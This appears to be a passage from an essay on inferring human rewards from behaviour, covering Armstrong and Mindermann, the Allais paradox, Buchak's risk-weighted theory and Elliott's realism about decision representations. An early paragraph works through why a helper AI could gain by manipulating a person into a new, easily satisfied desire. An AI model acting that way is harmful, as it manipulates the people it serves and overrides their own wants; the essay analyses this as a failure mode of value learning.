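When the agent is a person, the observer can also ask why they played safe. If the person says "I wanted the money and was silly about the odds", the observer can count the caution as a mistake. An answer like "I don't like gambling, and I'd do the same again" lets the observer attribute the caution to the person's reward instead.

What people say is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it too. The observer has to assume that people's statements express what they want, and this assumption can be wrong for ordinary reasons. For example, people regret good gambles that they happened to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that their answers can depend on the order of the questions. A helper could even produce the statements it is looking for, as when an advertiser manipulates people into buying a product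 and then concludes that they like it.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a helper may have a reason to give a person a new desire that is easy to satisfy. Suppose leaving the person alone gives a return of 5 by their original reward, while adding the new desire gives a return of 200 if that desire counts and 4 by the original reward. A helper that thinks there is a 1% chance that the new desire counts expects $0.01 \times 200 + 0.99 \times 4 = 5.96$ from interfering, which is more than the 5 from leaving the person alone, so it interferes.

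People may also change their minds after hearing an argument. The best-known evidence concerns the Allais paradox. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the options pay these amounts, in millions:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B because a million for certain is hard to refuse. They also prefer D to C because both are unlikely to pay and D pays more if it does. But A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the first 11 tickets, A is identical to C, and B to D. Savage's sure-thing principle therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D as well.

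Savage himself chose A and D at first. He then laid the options out by ticket, decided he had made an error, and switched to C. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examine whether he was entitled to call it an error. The question matters because some behavioural economists claim to find people's real preferences by correcting such errors. Dietrich and colleagues defend Savage's reasoning against the philosopher John Broome's criticism of arguments that assume people can reason their way into satisfying the requirements of rationality.

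In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave ordinary people a version of Allais's problem, in which their choices could follow or violate the principle. Participants then read an argument for the pattern they had not chosen and chose again. Some changed their minds, but violating the principle remained the most common pattern. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical. *Who accepts Savage’s axiom now?* reports a replication with 147 people and real incentives, in which violations again persisted after people read the argument against them.

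This is a problem for an observer who treats violations as slips, because people usually correct a slip when someone points it out. It is also a problem for one who relies on endorsement, because some participants would have endorsed different attitudes before and after reading a page of argument. Choosing which answer counts requires another normative assumption.

### Is risk aversion a want or a way of reasoning?

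People who persist in choosing A and D may have a consistent attitude to risk that expected utility theory leaves out. In that theory, risk aversion comes only from how much the outcomes are worth to the agent, as with square-root utility.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory adds a separate ingredient, a risk function $r$ that says how much weight the agent gives to the chance of doing better. For a gamble with two outcomes, where the better one has probability $p$, the value is

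$$u(\text{worse}) + r(p)\,\big(u(\text{better}) - u(\text{worse})\big)$$

Linear utility and $r(p) = p^2$ give the earlier agent, which values the original gamble at 2.5. It avoids risk even though every unit of money is worth the same to it. The theory also allows the common Allais choices. Suppose a million has a utility of 1 and five million a utility of 1.3. With the same risk function, A is worth 1 and B about 0.983, so the agent prefers A. C is worth 0.0121 and D 0.013, so it prefers D.

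Buchak holds that such an agent can be fully rational. She takes the risk function to describe how a person pursues their goals, not what they believe or which outcomes they desire, and she thinks reasonable people may differ in it. Her view therefore places caution in the planner without treating it as a mistake.

Defenders of expected utility reply that the table describes the outcomes too crudely, because regret makes getting nothing after turning down a certain million worse than merely getting nothing. If the regret lowers utility by $w$, option B is worth $0.89 + 0.13 - 0.01w$ with the same utilities, which is less than 1 once $w$ exceeds 2. A person who would feel this much regret maximises expected utility by choosing A and D, and their caution is counted as part of their reward.

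The reply works too easily, because with sufficiently fine descriptions of outcomes, every set of choices maximises some expected utility. $R_\pi$ is the extreme case. Broome proposed limiting these descriptions by separating two outcomes only if a rational person could prefer one to the other. That rule may be sensible, but applying it requires judging which preferences are rational, which is what the observer was trying to infer.

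H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley also classify risk aversion as a kind of want, but they explain it by the value people can place on chances themselves, rather than by regret. Someone might value each unit of money equally and still value an even chance of 10 at only 3, just as they might value a fair procedure as well as its result. An observer who adopts this account has to let the reward depend on probabilities. The risk-neutral agent's translated reward also depends on probabilities, because its penalty for each action is calculated from them.

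On Buchak's view, a person's risk attitude is part of their reasoning, and a helper should respect it. The helper therefore can't avoid this dispute just by respecting wants and correcting bad reasoning. Armstrong and Mindermann measure regret by expected return, which treats every departure from risk neutrality in the planner as a loss. The decomposition into planner and reward doesn't settle whether the helper should act on the person's caution, which matters more to the helper than where the observer puts it.

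### Whether equivalent descriptions describe the same mind

If two descriptions of an agent lead to the same preferences, there may be no fact about which is correct. Elliott considers this possibility in the draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. Suppose one agent believes a win has probability 0.5 and weights chances neutrally. Another has a degree of belief of 0.25 in the win, but its risk function $r(x) = \sqrt{x}$ turns 0.25 into 0.5. If their degrees of belief are related in this way for every event, the two agents have the same preferences between all options.

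Constructivists think that beliefs and utilities only summarise preferences, so they treat two assignments of beliefs and utilities that fit the same preferences as two descriptions of one agent. Elliott defends a realist view, on which beliefs are real psychological states that help to cause preferences. A realist can still accept that some differences are only notation. For example, we could multiply all degrees of belief by ten, or replace each probability $p$ with $10^p$ and adjust the rule for combining it with utility. Neither changes anything about the agent, just as converting metres to feet doesn't change a length.

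The test compares the whole theories that the descriptions come from. Two theories are equivalent if each independent ingredient of one can be translated, value by value, into an ingredient of the other, so that any combination still produces the same preferences. The rescaled versions of expected utility pass. Theories with a risk function have an additional ingredient, so on the usual reading they fail, and the two agents above have different minds. Elliott describes another reading, on which the lower degree of belief and the risk function together make up the probability in expected utility theory. A description that moves the difference into state-dependent utilities also fails the test.

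Elliott doesn't discuss multiplier preferences, but they seem to resemble the case of the risk function, because their degree of distrust, $\theta$, is an ingredient that expected utility theory lacks. If they do, the agent with exponential utility and its distrustful counterpart really are different, although they make the same choices in every situation. The observer's question would then have an answer, but the observer couldn't find it from behaviour.

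### A utility fitted to a pessimist

A similar disagreement came up in an online discussion of whether infra-Bayesian agents could learn human values. One participant warned that the utility function that makes an agent follow a good policy depends on how the agent makes decisions. If the agent reasons from the worst case, the right utility function may look weird to people, which would be a problem for any method that relies on people to check what the system has learned.

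The other participant replied that a system which learns values well should rank outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, as people do. This ranking fixes its utility function up to scale and zero point, so people should be able to make sense of the function. The first participant answered that people lack a unique utility function, and asked whether such a match was a goal or a guarantee.

The gamble shows that both can be right about different functions. Suppose a person is risk-neutral, wants money and takes the gamble. A robust agent that allows for win probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7 values the gamble at 3, so it will imitate this person if it gets an extra reward of more than 1 for gambling. Nobody would recognise that extra reward as something the person wants. If the agent instead learns the person's actual utility, which is money, people will find that utility sensible, but the agent will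 refuse the gamble. To match both the person's utility and choice here, its lowest win probability would have to be at least 0.4.
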